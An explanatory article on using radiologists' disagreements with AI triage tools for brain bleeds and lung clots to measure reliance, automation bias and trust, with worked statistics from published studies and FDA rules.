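# Radiologist disagreement with AI triage tools as a measure of reliance, automation bias and trust

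## AI triage tools, second readers and automation bias

An AI triage tool is software that analyses medical scans as they arrive and flags those that may show an urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain or a blood clot in the lungs, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first one in 2018, for suspected strokes. The tools now cover a much wider range of findings. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) describes a single product that checks for bowel perforation and a collapsed lung, among other findings. The radiologist still reads every scan, writes the report and can disagree with the software. Researchers and hospitals count those disagreements to try to learn whether radiologists rely on the software too much or too little.

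When AI flags a bleed on a head CT taken after a fall and the radiologist reports the scan as normal, the radiologist may have caught a false alarm or missed a real bleed. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) contains examples of both. Experts who re-read the scans found one bleed that the AI had flagged and the report had missed. They also found 46 scans that the AI had flagged with no bleed present, most often because of calcium deposits inside the skull (16 of the 46), which look bright on CT much as fresh blood does. The reports differed from the expert reading on only three scans, and the AI was right on all three, so the radiologists must have correctly reported no bleed on all 46. They therefore rejected 47 flags and were right about 46 of them. Someone who knew only that a radiologist had rejected a flag could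 reasonably assume the radiologist was right, but these odds are specific to this tool and these patients, and working them out required an expert re-reading.

### How a triage tool changes a reading list

Triage software analyses each scan before the radiologist reads it and returns a yes or a no. It then flags the "yes" scans or moves them up the list, and the radiologist reads them first. Without the software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival unless a physician asks for an immediate reading.

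*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses queueing theory to model how AI triage affects waiting times. In the simplest version of the model, if five scans an hour arrive at random for one radiologist who reads six an hour on average, the average scan waits 50 minutes. If the AI then flags one scan in ten, and the radiologist interrupts other work to read each flagged scan immediately, flagged scans wait about one minute on average and unflagged scans about 55. A bleed that the AI misses therefore waits nearly an hour longer than one it catches, but only about five minutes longer than it would have waited without AI. The time saved on flagged scans is greatest in departments that are busy and short of staff.

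Triage tools differ in what they show the radiologist. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool for pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lungs) across a large academic health system. When the AI detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the list and a bright orange alert appears, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. When it detects none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. Radiologists in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) had a plainer display, with one yes-or-no flag for the whole examination and a notification for positive results. Both displays also show negative results, so a radiologist opening an unflagged scan knows that the AI found nothing in it.

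### Triage on paper, second reading in practice

US regulation treats AI triage software as an aid for deciding which scans to read first. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a triage device notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting. It does not mark or highlight any location in the original image or remove scans from the queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry adds that the device provides no information from its image analysis beyond triage and notification.

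Software that helps make the diagnosis falls under other rules. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw covers programs that direct the radiologist's attention to suspicious parts of an image, and eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers programs that characterise a lesion already found. For both classes, the manufacturer must show that readers perform better with the device than without it. A manufacturer of triage software must instead show effective triage, for instance a shorter time to review, and report how accurate the algorithm is on its own. It can therefore satisfy the triage rule without testing how the output changes what radiologists conclude.

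The FDA anticipated the problem. Its 2020 order lists, among the risks of the device, that clinicians might use the triage output for primary interpretation or as an adjunct to diagnosis. Triage and diagnosis are hard to keep separate at a workstation. For example, BriefCase-Triage looks for lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons, and its notifications include preview images. An FDA clearance document describes these images as informational and not for diagnostic use beyond notification, but the radiologist has still seen a picture of the suspected clot.

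Timing also makes it harder to distinguish triage tools from second readers, which are people or AI systems that read a scan in addition to the first reader. For the median radiologist in the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the alert arrived after the scan was already open in 99.7% of cases. An alert that arrives then is too late to move the scan up the queue and can only give the radiologist the AI's answer, so the paper describes the AI as a "concurrent second reader".

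*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, lists concurrent, second-reader and triage use as different modes and notes that the mode may affect how to analyse performance. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer before signing the report, the answer may already have influenced the report, so a disagreement doesn't compare two separate opinions as it would if two people had read the scan independently. For example, a radiologist inclined to call a scan clear might notice the AI's alert, look again and report a clot. The data would record an agreement but not the change of mind.

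### The four combinations

The AI and the radiologist each give a yes or a no, so there are four combinations. The percentages below, from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, are the shares of lung scans in each combination after the tool was introduced.

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-positive** | Agreement: 8.9% | Rejected flag: 1.7% |
| **AI-negative** | Unflagged finding: 1.6% | Agreement: 87.8% |

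A rejected flag is a scan that the AI marks but on which the radiologist reports no finding. An unflagged finding is one that the radiologist reports but the AI did not mark. If the radiologist is right, a rejected flag is a false positive by the AI, and an unflagged finding is a false negative.

The two disagreement cells contain almost the same number of scans, but the AI flagged only about a tenth of all scans. Radiologists therefore rejected roughly one flag in six, while they reported a clot on fewer than one in fifty of the unflagged scans. The combined disagreement rate of 3.3% obscures that difference, so a usable measure needs separate rates for AI-positive and AI-negative scans.

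The two kinds of error also harm patients differently. A wrongly rejected flag leaves a patient with an untreated clot or bleed. If a radiologist wrongly reports something the tool did not flag, a healthy patient receives a diagnosis and perhaps blood thinners. In the head-injury study, radiologists rejected 47 flags and reported 13 findings that the tool had not flagged. They were right about 11 of those 13, and in the other two they reported bleeding that was not there.

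### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, which leads people to accept its errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a much-cited definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

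Automation bias includes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the AI flags a calcium deposit as a bleed and the radiologist reports a bleed. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the automation did not point it out, as when the AI does not flag a small bleed and the radiologist, seeing no alert, misses it too. Both also occur elsewhere in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose software failed to raise an alert missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants with no software, and participants also acted on false alerts.

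In both kinds of error, the radiologist agrees with the AI. The radiologist who reports the calcium deposit as a bleed is counted in the top-left cell of the table, and the one who passes over the small bleed is counted in the bottom-right. The two disagreement cells contain only scans on which the radiologist did not go along with the AI, so a department won't find cases of automation bias by searching them. Disagreements can reveal the bias only indirectly, when there are fewer than would be expected with an AI of known accuracy, and the department has to estimate that expected number first.

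A radiologist and an AI tool can make the same error without automation bias. For example, both may miss a bleed a few millimetres across because it is hard to see. The radiologist's miss is due to automation bias only if they would have found the bleed without the AI, and we cannot determine that from the scan alone.

Complacency comes a step earlier, in the checking. A complacent radiologist looks less carefully because the automation is usually right, so radiologists may supervise a better tool less closely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. Brady and colleagues also say that fatigue and short staffing may worsen automation bias. The article on clinical safety adds that automation bias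 is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, as the lung-clot tool does for the scans it leaves unflagged, about nine in ten.

Reliance ordinarily means letting the AI's output shape the decision, which is not in itself a problem. A radiologist who looks again because of an alert and finds a clot has relied on the AI to the patient's benefit. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. The missed bleed in the head-injury study would count as under-reliance if the radiologist saw the flag and dismissed it, but as an ordinary oversight if the radiologist never noticed the flag.

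Trust is an attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by survey, while reliance is behaviour. A radiologist who distrusts a tool may still follow its flags, perhaps for fear of having to explain a missed clot in court, and one who trusts it may overrule it whenever the images seem clear.

### Compliance and Meyer's sense of reliance

Research on warning systems makes a finer distinction, between compliance and reliance, that fits the two kinds of disagreement well. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students did a visual detection task, modelled on controlling a production process, with the help of a yes-or-no warning. They adjusted only partly to the warning's validity and kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer suggested that compliance and reliance might be two dimensions of trust in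 a warning system, and in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) treated them as two forms of response.

Compliance is acting on an alarm as if it were true. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is *not* acting when no alarm sounds. Meyer's example is a cockpit system that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. The pilot complies by responding to a warning and relies by leaving the carburettor alone because there is no warning.

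For a radiologist, compliance concerns flagged scans, and rejecting a flag is a refusal to comply. Reliance, in Meyer's sense, concerns unflagged scans. A radiologist who relies on the AI searches a scan less thoroughly because of the grey mark, while one who does not will search anyway and sometimes report a clot that the AI did not mark. Findings on unflagged scans track reliance less closely than rejected flags track compliance, because a radiologist can make a correct finding there only if the AI missed something. If the AI misses nothing, even the most diligent radiologist will find nothing to disagree about.

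Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance, in Meyer's sense. In their experiment, 32 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One alarm caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but also gave 32 false alarms. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect one. Students with the false-alarm-prone version responded to alerts more slowly and also tracked the target worse while the alarm was silent, which the researchers took as a sign that these students were checking the gauge for themselves.

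Triage tools can also raise far more false alarms than they miss findings. The brain-bleed tool in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) raised 203 false flags on emergency patients and missed eight bleeds. If radiologists behave as the students did, a run of false flags would make them search the unflagged scans harder too, and they could report more findings on those scans even if the AI missed no more than before. Watching a gauge is very different from reading scans, but the students' result is reason enough to be wary of treating the two disagreement rates as independent.

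### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

The same emergency study shows why a disagreement rate can't be interpreted on its own. A radiologist who copied the tool's answer on every scan would have had a disagreement rate of zero, but would have reported 203 bleeds that did not exist and missed eight that did. A radiologist who was right every time would have disagreed with the tool 211 times, or on about one scan in four. Any lower rate would have meant that the radiologist had accepted some of the tool's errors.

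With a much more accurate tool, the same low disagreement rate could be what a hospital wants. It could also reflect easy scans, with large clots or obviously clear arteries, on which a competent radiologist and a competent algorithm would agree independently. A low rate can therefore come from an accurate AI, a deferential radiologist, an easy caseload or any combination of these.

Telling them apart requires knowing what the patient actually had, and in routine work that knowledge often comes late or never. Harrison.ai, a maker of imaging AI, petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption from premarket review for triage, detection and diagnostic software (FDA notice, 2025). It argued, among other things, that radiologists would readily detect changes in the software that affected safety. The FDA refused in April 2026, answering that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader,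 the software and the true state of disease agree until the output has already led to a misdiagnosis (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

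## Counting disagreements and working out how many to expect

To count disagreements, a department sorts scans into the four cells and calculates separate disagreement rates for AI-positive and AI-negative scans. The arithmetic is simple, but the department must use judgement to decide which scans to include, which AI result to use and how to establish what the radiologist thought. Each of these choices can change the rates even when radiologists' behaviour does not change.

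### Choosing the scans

A department can count every scan from a fixed period or draw a random sample. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used a random sample. A British teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, had run 27,432 urgent head CTs through a brain-bleed tool. The researchers drew 1,416 and kept 1,315 after removing duplicates. The tool had flagged only 165 of these. Checking the unflagged scans as well was far more work, but it allowed the researchers to look for bleeds that the tool had missed.

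Excluding flawed scans from a study makes a tool look more accurate than it is in daily use. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the emergency study from a Danish hospital, left out 36 of 880 scans because they were incomplete or because motion or metal had badly degraded the images. Radiologists still have to read such scans, and AI tends to make errors on them. In the British audit, motion accounted for 21 of the 69 false flags.

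The mix of patients also affects the number of disagreements. The 29,766 head CTs in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) came from 14 hospitals. Most were from emergency patients, but nearly 2,000 were from inpatients and about 600 from outpatients. If bleeds are rarer in one of these groups, a larger share of its flags will be false, and a department that starts scanning more such patients will see more rejected flags. The FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests recommends reporting results separately by site and by relevant patient group.

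### Using the AI result that the radiologist saw

A radiologist can't reject a flag that arrives after the report is signed, but a late flag looks like a rejection if it is counted. To exclude late flags, researchers need to know when each AI result reached the radiologist and when the report was signed. Not every study has these times. The Danish study, for instance, did not measure how long the tool took to deliver its notifications.

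Sometimes the AI produces no result. In *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) studied a brain-bleed tool in the teleradiology service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They excluded the 3,383 of 61,704 scans (5.5%) on which the tool returned an error, leaving 58,321. Had they counted the errors as negatives, every bleed on those scans would have looked like a miss. If bleeds were as common on those scans as on the rest, this would have added about 91 apparent misses to the roughly 384 real ones.

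It is easy to count a failed AI run as a negative result without noticing. In the Danish study, a scan counted as AI-negative if the archive held no image marked "suspected hemorrhage", so a failed run would have looked like a negative result. Flanders and colleagues did not record the number of failed runs.

A count of disagreements that spans a software update can also mix results from two tools with different accuracy. The Danish hospital used version 1.0 of a tool called RAPID ICH. Its FDA clearance listed a sensitivity of 89.9% (the share of scans with a bleed that the tool flags) and a specificity of 94.3% (the share of scans without a bleed that it leaves unflagged). For version 3.0, the figures were 96.8% and 100%.

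Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran old scans through new software to compare the initial and current versions of a brain-bleed algorithm on 2,960 scans. This method works well for comparing versions but badly for counting disagreements, because it replaces the answer the radiologist saw with one that did not exist at the time. A department should keep the original output and its version number, and start a new count after each update. It should also record changes to the display. The lung-clot platform that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied became more closely integrated with the reading software over the years, which could have changed how radiologists responded to it.

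### Establishing what the radiologist thought

Most large studies take the radiologist's opinion from the written report, which a person or program then has to classify as a yes or a no. Flanders and colleagues used nine language models to classify the "impression", the summary at the end of the report. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the impressions, including all those where the models' consensus differed from the triage tool's result. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. For instance, an impression that reads "no change" does not show whether there was a bleed to begin with.

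The models also made errors, often counting bruising of the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. When the researchers scored the triage tool against four combinations of models, its Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. The tool and the scans were the same each time, and only the method of reading the reports changed.

Dropping the hedged reports could bias the rejection rate, because they are probably most common on difficult scans, where disagreements also tend to occur. The FDA guidance warns that discarding equivocal results is likely to bias the estimates, and suggests calculating everything twice, once with the equivocal results as positives and once as negatives. Suppose that out of 100 flags, radiologists clearly reject 60, clearly accept 26 and hedge on 14. The rejection rate is 60% if the hedged reports count as acceptances and 74% if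 they count as rejections. Dropping them gives a single figure of about 70%, which doesn't show this uncertainty.

In teaching hospitals, a trainee often drafts the report and a senior radiologist revises and signs it. If the trainee dismisses a flag and the senior radiologist reinstates the finding, the signed report shows agreement with the AI, although the trainee disagreed. Anyone counting disagreements should therefore keep both the draft and the final version, and record who wrote each.

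A more direct method is to have radiologists click "agree" or "disagree" when they see the AI result. According to Flanders and colleagues, radiologists often resist such requests and many don't comply. The responses collected may not be typical, since radiologists may be more likely to click when the AI has made an obvious mistake.

The last option is to use a separate reader. In the British audit, 30 radiologists reviewed scans that colleagues had already reported. Each auditor looked at the scan first, then at the original report and the AI output, and recorded whether they agreed with the AI. The Danish study used a first-year trainee who saw neither the AI output nor the experts' answers. Separate readers can show how often a tool differs from a competent person, but not whether the radiologist who wrote the original report accepted the AI output. Pettet and colleagues left that question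 out of their analysis.

### Filling the cells and dividing

The British audit produced these counts:

| | Auditor finds a bleed | Auditor finds no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-positive** | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| **AI-negative** | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |

The auditors rejected 69 of 165 flags, or 42%, and found bleeds on 16 of 1,150 unflagged scans, or 1.4%. The denominators are the row totals for flagged and unflagged scans, because the radiologist knows when reading a scan whether the AI has flagged it.

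Many studies divide by the column totals instead. Pettet and colleagues report a "positive percent agreement" of 85.7%, because the tool flagged 96 of the 112 scans on which the auditors found a bleed. The auditors accepted a smaller share of the tool's flags, 58%. In its guidance, the FDA cautions that a test's agreement with its comparator differs from the comparator's agreement with the test, and asks researchers to state which they have calculated.

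A department with several radiologists must also decide how to average their rejection rates. Suppose one radiologist reads 900 flagged scans and rejects 10% of the flags, while another reads 100 and rejects 50%. Together they reject 140 of 1,000 flags, or 14%, but the average of their two rates is 30%. The first figure describes a typical flagged scan and the second a typical radiologist. The department's overall rate can also change when the rota changes, even if each radiologist's own rate stays the same.

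### Why overall agreement and Cohen's kappa mislead

The AI and the auditors agreed on 93.5% of scans in the British audit. But the auditors found bleeds on only 112 scans, so a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 91.5% of the time. The AI caught 96 of those bleeds, yet its overall agreement was only two percentage points higher than that of a tool that caught none.

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two readers would reach by chance, given how often each says yes:

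kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the audit, the AI marked 12.5% of scans positive and the auditors marked 8.5% positive. By chance, both would mark about 1.1% of scans positive and 80.0% negative, for a chance agreement of 81.1%. The observed agreement was 93.5%, so kappa is (93.5 − 81.1) / (100 − 81.1), or 0.66.

Neither kappa nor overall agreement distinguishes false flags from missed bleeds. If the tool had raised 16 false flags and missed 69 bleeds, instead of the other way round, overall agreement would still be 93.5% and kappa would still be 0.66. The auditors would have rejected 14% of flags instead of 42%, but they would have found bleeds on 5.7% of unflagged scans instead of 1.4%, so the tool would be much more dangerous to rely on.

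Kappa also depends heavily on how common the finding is. *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* gives an invented example of two pairs of readers, each with 20,000 diagnoses and a kappa of 0.5, in which one pair disagrees 5,320 times and the other 121 times. Alternatives to kappa, such as Gwet's AC1, can give a very different impression of the same data. In the British audit, AC1 was 0.92, which Pettet and colleagues describe as almost perfect agreement, although the auditors had rejected two flags in five. The FDA discourages using any measure of overall agreement on its own.

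### How often a perfect reader would disagree

Whether 42% is a lot of rejected flags depends on how many of the flags were false. A radiologist who is always right rejects every false flag and no true ones. Such a radiologist also finds every bleed that the AI missed and reports nothing else on the unflagged scans. The expected rates follow from the AI's predictive values. Positive predictive value is the share of AI-positive scans that really have the finding, and negative predictive value is the share of AI-negative scans that really don't. So for a perfect reader:

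- share of flags rejected = 1 − positive predictive value
- share of unflagged scans with a reported finding = 1 − negative predictive value

The predictive values depend on the tool's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence, which is the share of all scans that have the finding. In the veterans' study, prevalence was 2.70%, sensitivity 75.6% and specificity 92.1%. Out of 10,000 scans, 270 would have a bleed. The tool would flag 204 of those and miss 66. Of the 9,730 scans without a bleed, it would wrongly flag 7.9%, or 769. A perfect reader would therefore reject 769 of the 973 flags, or 79%, and would find the 66 missed bleeds among the 9,027 unflagged scans, disagreeing with the tool on 0.7% of them.

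The table compares these figures with the same calculation at 20% prevalence and with the Danish results scaled up to 10,000 scans. The unscaled Danish counts are 55 bleeds caught, 8 missed, 203 false flags and 578 scans correctly left unflagged.

| Per 10,000 scans | Veterans' study, 2.7% prevalence | Same tool at 20% prevalence | Danish study, 7.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 973 | 2,144 | 3,057 |
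| False flags | 769 | 632 | 2,405 |
| Missed bleeds | 66 | 488 | 95 |
| Flags a perfect reader rejects | 79% | 29% | 79% |
| Unflagged scans on which a perfect reader finds a bleed | 0.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| All scans on which a perfect reader disagrees | 8.3% | 11.2% | 25.0% |

The expected share of flags rejected falls from 79% to 29% between the first two columns, even though the tool and the reader are the same. A radiologist who moved from a general teleradiology list to a trauma centre could therefore reject a much smaller share of flags without trusting the tool any more than before. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not if bleeds at the trauma centre are larger and easier to see. The two summary measures of agreement move in opposite directions between these columns. Overall agreement with the perfect reader falls from 91.7% to 88.8%,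 while kappa rises from 0.30 to 0.66.

The Danish tool's specificity was only 74%, so it flagged nearly a third of all scans, and a radiologist using it would see three times as many flags as one using the veterans' tool. But bleeds were also almost three times as common at the Danish hospital, so the expected rejection rate is the same for both tools.

Comparing the number of rejections with the benchmark gives the minimum number of errors that radiologists accepted. Suppose that radiologists reading the veterans' scans had rejected only 60% of the 973 flags, or 584. Since 769 flags were false, they would have accepted at least 185 false flags, no matter which ones they rejected. This assumes that the number of false flags is right.

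### Where the predictive values come from

That proviso is hard to meet. Del Gaizo and colleagues used the radiologist's own report as the reference standard for judging the AI, so a "false positive" in their data is a flag that the radiologist rejected. One minus their positive predictive value equals the observed rejection rate by definition, and comparing the two would always make the radiologists look perfect. Their figures illustrate the arithmetic well, but they can't show whether those radiologists relied on the tool too much. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their study, because the radiologists whose reports they used had access to the AI results.

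The Danish figures are better suited to the purpose. Two senior neuroradiologists who had not seen the AI output labelled every scan, and they agreed on 842 of the 844 before discussing the other two. Even so, 844 scans leave considerable uncertainty. The confidence interval for positive predictive value ran from 16.5% to 26.8%, so the expected share of rejected flags could range from 73% to 84%. For unflagged scans, the expected disagreement rate could range from 0.6% to 2.7%.

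Manufacturers' figures are a poor substitute for local ones. At the Danish hospital, 79% of the AI's flags were false, so a perfect reader would have rejected 79% of them. The expected share would have been 44% using the sensitivity and specificity from the FDA clearance for version 1.0, and zero using those for version 3.0, because a specificity of 100% leaves no false flags. A manager who expected 44% might have concluded that radiologists who correctly rejected 79% were resisting the AI. Published predictive values can mislead even more, because they depend on how common bleeds are in the scans studied, and in two earlier validation studies of RAPID ICH, 52% of scans showed a bleed.

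### Allowing for a reader who sometimes errs

Real radiologists miss bleeds and occasionally report ones that aren't there. Let *s* be the share of real bleeds that the radiologist finds, and *c* the share of bleed-free scans that the radiologist correctly clears. Write PPV and NPV for the two predictive values. If the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the expected rates become:

- share of flags rejected = (1 − PPV) × *c* + PPV × (1 − *s*)
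- share of unflagged scans with a reported finding = (1 − NPV) × *s* + NPV × (1 − *c*)

In each line, the first term counts the disagreements in which the radiologist is right, and the second counts those in which the AI is right.

If a radiologist finds 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 99% of bleed-free scans, the expected share of rejected flags in the veterans' data hardly changes, from 79.0% to 79.3%, but the expected disagreement rate on unflagged scans more than doubles, from 0.7% to 1.7%. Almost all unflagged scans are free of bleeding, so wrongly reporting a bleed on just 1% of them produces more disagreements (about 90 per 10,000 scans) than all the bleeds the tool missed. A rise in findings on unflagged scans might therefore be blamed on the AI missing more bleeds, when the cause was a new radiologist reporting bleeds that weren't there.

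The trainee in the Danish study is a more extreme case, having found 60 of the 63 bleeds without the AI but also reported 72 that weren't there. Under the formulas, this trainee would be expected to reject 72% of the AI's flags and report a bleed on 10.4% of unflagged scans. A perfect reader would reject 79% of the flags and report a bleed on 1.4% of unflagged scans.

These numbers hold only if the trainee and the AI err independently, which is unlikely. A calcification that the software mistakes for a bleed may mislead a beginner too. If all 72 of the trainee's false alarms fell on scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, and all three misses on bleeds that the AI had missed, the trainee would reject only 51% of flags. If none of the errors overlapped, the trainee would reject 80%. So a rejection rate of 51%, far below the perfect reader's 79%, could come from someone who had never seen the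 AI's answers. Before a department attributes such a shortfall to automation bias, it needs to know how its radiologists read comparable scans without the tool, and which scans they get wrong.

### Why each response should follow its own predictive value

Compliance should follow positive predictive value, because once an alarm has sounded, whether to act on it depends on how likely it is to be true and how serious each kind of mistake would be, not on how many problems the system has missed. By the same reasoning, reliance in Meyer's sense should follow negative predictive value. In the veterans' study, a flag raised the chance of a bleed from 2.7% to 21%, and its absence lowered the chance to 0.7%.

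If the veterans' tool raised twice as many false flags, its positive predictive value would drop from 21% to 12%, but the chance of a bleed on an unflagged scan would barely change, from 0.7% to 0.8%. Sensible users would therefore comply less but rely, in Meyer's sense, about as much as before, which is a prediction that experimenters can test.

In Dixon and colleagues' study, however, students given the false-alarm-prone system relied less on its silence too, even though they knew in advance what kind of error to expect. They also told failures from normal readings less accurately than students who had no alarm.

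The experimenters knew whether each trial contained a failure, so the benchmark can be applied to their data. The false-alarm-prone system gave 72 alarms, 32 of them false, so a perfect operator would have rejected 44%. The students rejected about 33%. They wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms and wrongly rejected 7% of the true ones. The miss-prone system stayed silent on 72 trials, 32 of which contained a failure, so a perfect operator would again have disagreed on 44%. The students disagreed on about 52%. They caught 95% of the failures that the system missed, but also reported a failure on 18% of the silent trials that had none. By this measure, the students using the false-alarm-prone system complied too much, although they took an average of 1.7 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.4 seconds with a perfect alarm.

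Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might have reduced reliance as well. The alarms may have been disruptive because there were so many, or students may have begun checking the gauge early to be ready for the next one. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have made the whole system seem unreliable to the students.

### Later experiments on whether the two are independent

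Unlike real triage tools, the alarms in that experiment made many errors of one kind and none of the other. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, tested alarms that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, half of which contained it. Before each image, they saw either a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue. For some students, the cues had a positive predictive value of either 75% or 95%, with negative predictive value fixed at 90%. For the rest, the negative predictive value was either 75% or 95%, with positive predictive value fixed at 90%.

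The researchers measured how much each cue changed a student's readiness to report a target, compared with blocks of trials that had no cues. Changing negative predictive value had no detectable effect on compliance, but changing positive predictive value affected reliance, in Meyer's sense. When 95% of red cues were correct, students became less ready to report a target after a green cue. When only 75% of red cues were correct, green cues had no measurable influence, although they were right 90% of the time in both groups.

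This counts against the idea that false alarms do more damage just because they are easier to notice. Students saw a red or green cue on every trial and learned after each one whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system. They cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses reduced reliance disproportionately, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in positive predictive value.

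In an experiment by Rice (2009), people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an unreliable aid. The aid's misses lowered compliance as well as reliance, though compliance fell less. The digit experiment had 15 students in each group, so it could easily have been too small to detect such an effect. It is fairly well established that false alarms weaken reliance, but much less clear that misses leave compliance unchanged.

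The students in the digit experiment also gave the cues too little weight. Even with the better cues, they distinguished targets from non-targets less well than if they had copied the cue every time. A trained radiologist, by contrast, is often more accurate than the tool, and in Denmark even the first-year trainee was.

The finding about green cues may not carry over to radiology. If it did, radiologists would ignore the negative results of a tool whose flags are right only one time in five, and would search every scan as if they had no tool. But half the students' images contained a target, whereas only one in 37 of the veterans' scans contained a bleed. When bleeds are that rare, radiologists expect a normal scan before the AI has produced any result, so they may search an unflagged scan too quickly even if they don't trust the tool at all.

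## Finding out who was right

Studies of triage tools often count every flag the radiologist rejects as a false positive, although some of those patients do have a bleed.

Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, tested a brain-bleed tool on 4,946 emergency head CTs from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 hospitals in its teleradiology network. Radiologists had reported the scans without AI, so none of them had seen a flag and dismissed it, but the researchers could compare each report with the tool's result. Excluding two undecided scans, the tool flagged 117 that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding. Neuroradiologists who had seen neither the reports nor the tool's results found a bleed on 29 of these, so counting all 117 as false positives would have been wrong for about one in four.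 In the head-injury study, the same assumption would have been wrong for one rejected flag in 47.

Findings on unflagged scans need checking too. The Berlin radiologists reported 43 bleeds that the tool did not flag, and the neuroradiologists confirmed 33 of them.

### Splitting agreements as well as disagreements

A reference standard, the best available evidence of what the patient had, splits each of the four combinations in two. The table shows the Berlin counts.

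| | Bleed present | No bleed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-positive, reported as a bleed (205)** | Both right | Both wrong |
| **AI-positive, reported as clear (117)** | AI right: 29 | Radiologist right: 88 |
| **AI-negative, reported as a bleed (43)** | Radiologist right: 33 | AI right: 10 |
| **AI-negative, reported as clear (4,579)** | Both wrong | Both right |

The top and bottom rows have no separate counts because the neuroradiologists re-read only the disagreements. Cases of over-reliance fall in those rows. The top right cell contains false flags that radiologists accepted, and the bottom left contains bleeds they missed because the tool did not flag them.

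Suppose a tool misses 30 bleeds. One group of radiologists finds all 30, and another, reassured by the lack of flags, finds only 10. If experts re-read only the unflagged scans on which a group disagreed with the tool, they will find the first group right in all 30 cases and the second right in all 10. Both groups get a perfect score, although the second missed 20 bleeds.

Kundisch and colleagues judged the chance of an error to be "vanishingly small" when the radiologist and the tool agreed. That is reasonable for a single scan, but the number of missed bleeds can still matter. The tool missed 33 (14%) of the 238 real bleeds that radiologists had reported, and it caught 29 that radiologists had overlooked. If it also missed 14% of the overlooked bleeds, then about five more were missed by both. Those five would be one in a thousand of the scans with an agreed negative result, but nearly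 2% of all the bleeds.

The true number could be higher or lower, depending on whether the same bleeds are hard for both the tool and the radiologists. Subarachnoid bleeds, which spread thinly over the surface of the brain, accounted for 13 misses each. But 16 of the tool's misses lay just under the skull, compared with 7 of the radiologists'. Since these radiologists had not seen the AI's answers, automation bias could not have caused any of the misses they shared with the tool.

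### What can serve as a reference standard

No standard is at once cheap, quick and free of bias.

| Standard | Cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | One extra reading per scan | Days | One person's errors, and deference to the report or AI output if it is visible |
| Expert panel | Several expert readings, plus discussion | Weeks | Experts may share blind spots |
| Follow-up imaging | Low if already ordered | Hours to months | Doctors re-scan the patients they worry about, and the finding may have changed |
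| Pathology | High, and invasive | Days to weeks | Doctors take tissue mostly from patients whose scans looked suspicious |
| Later diagnosis | Staff time to search records | Months to years | Mild findings heal unnoticed, and patients go to other hospitals |

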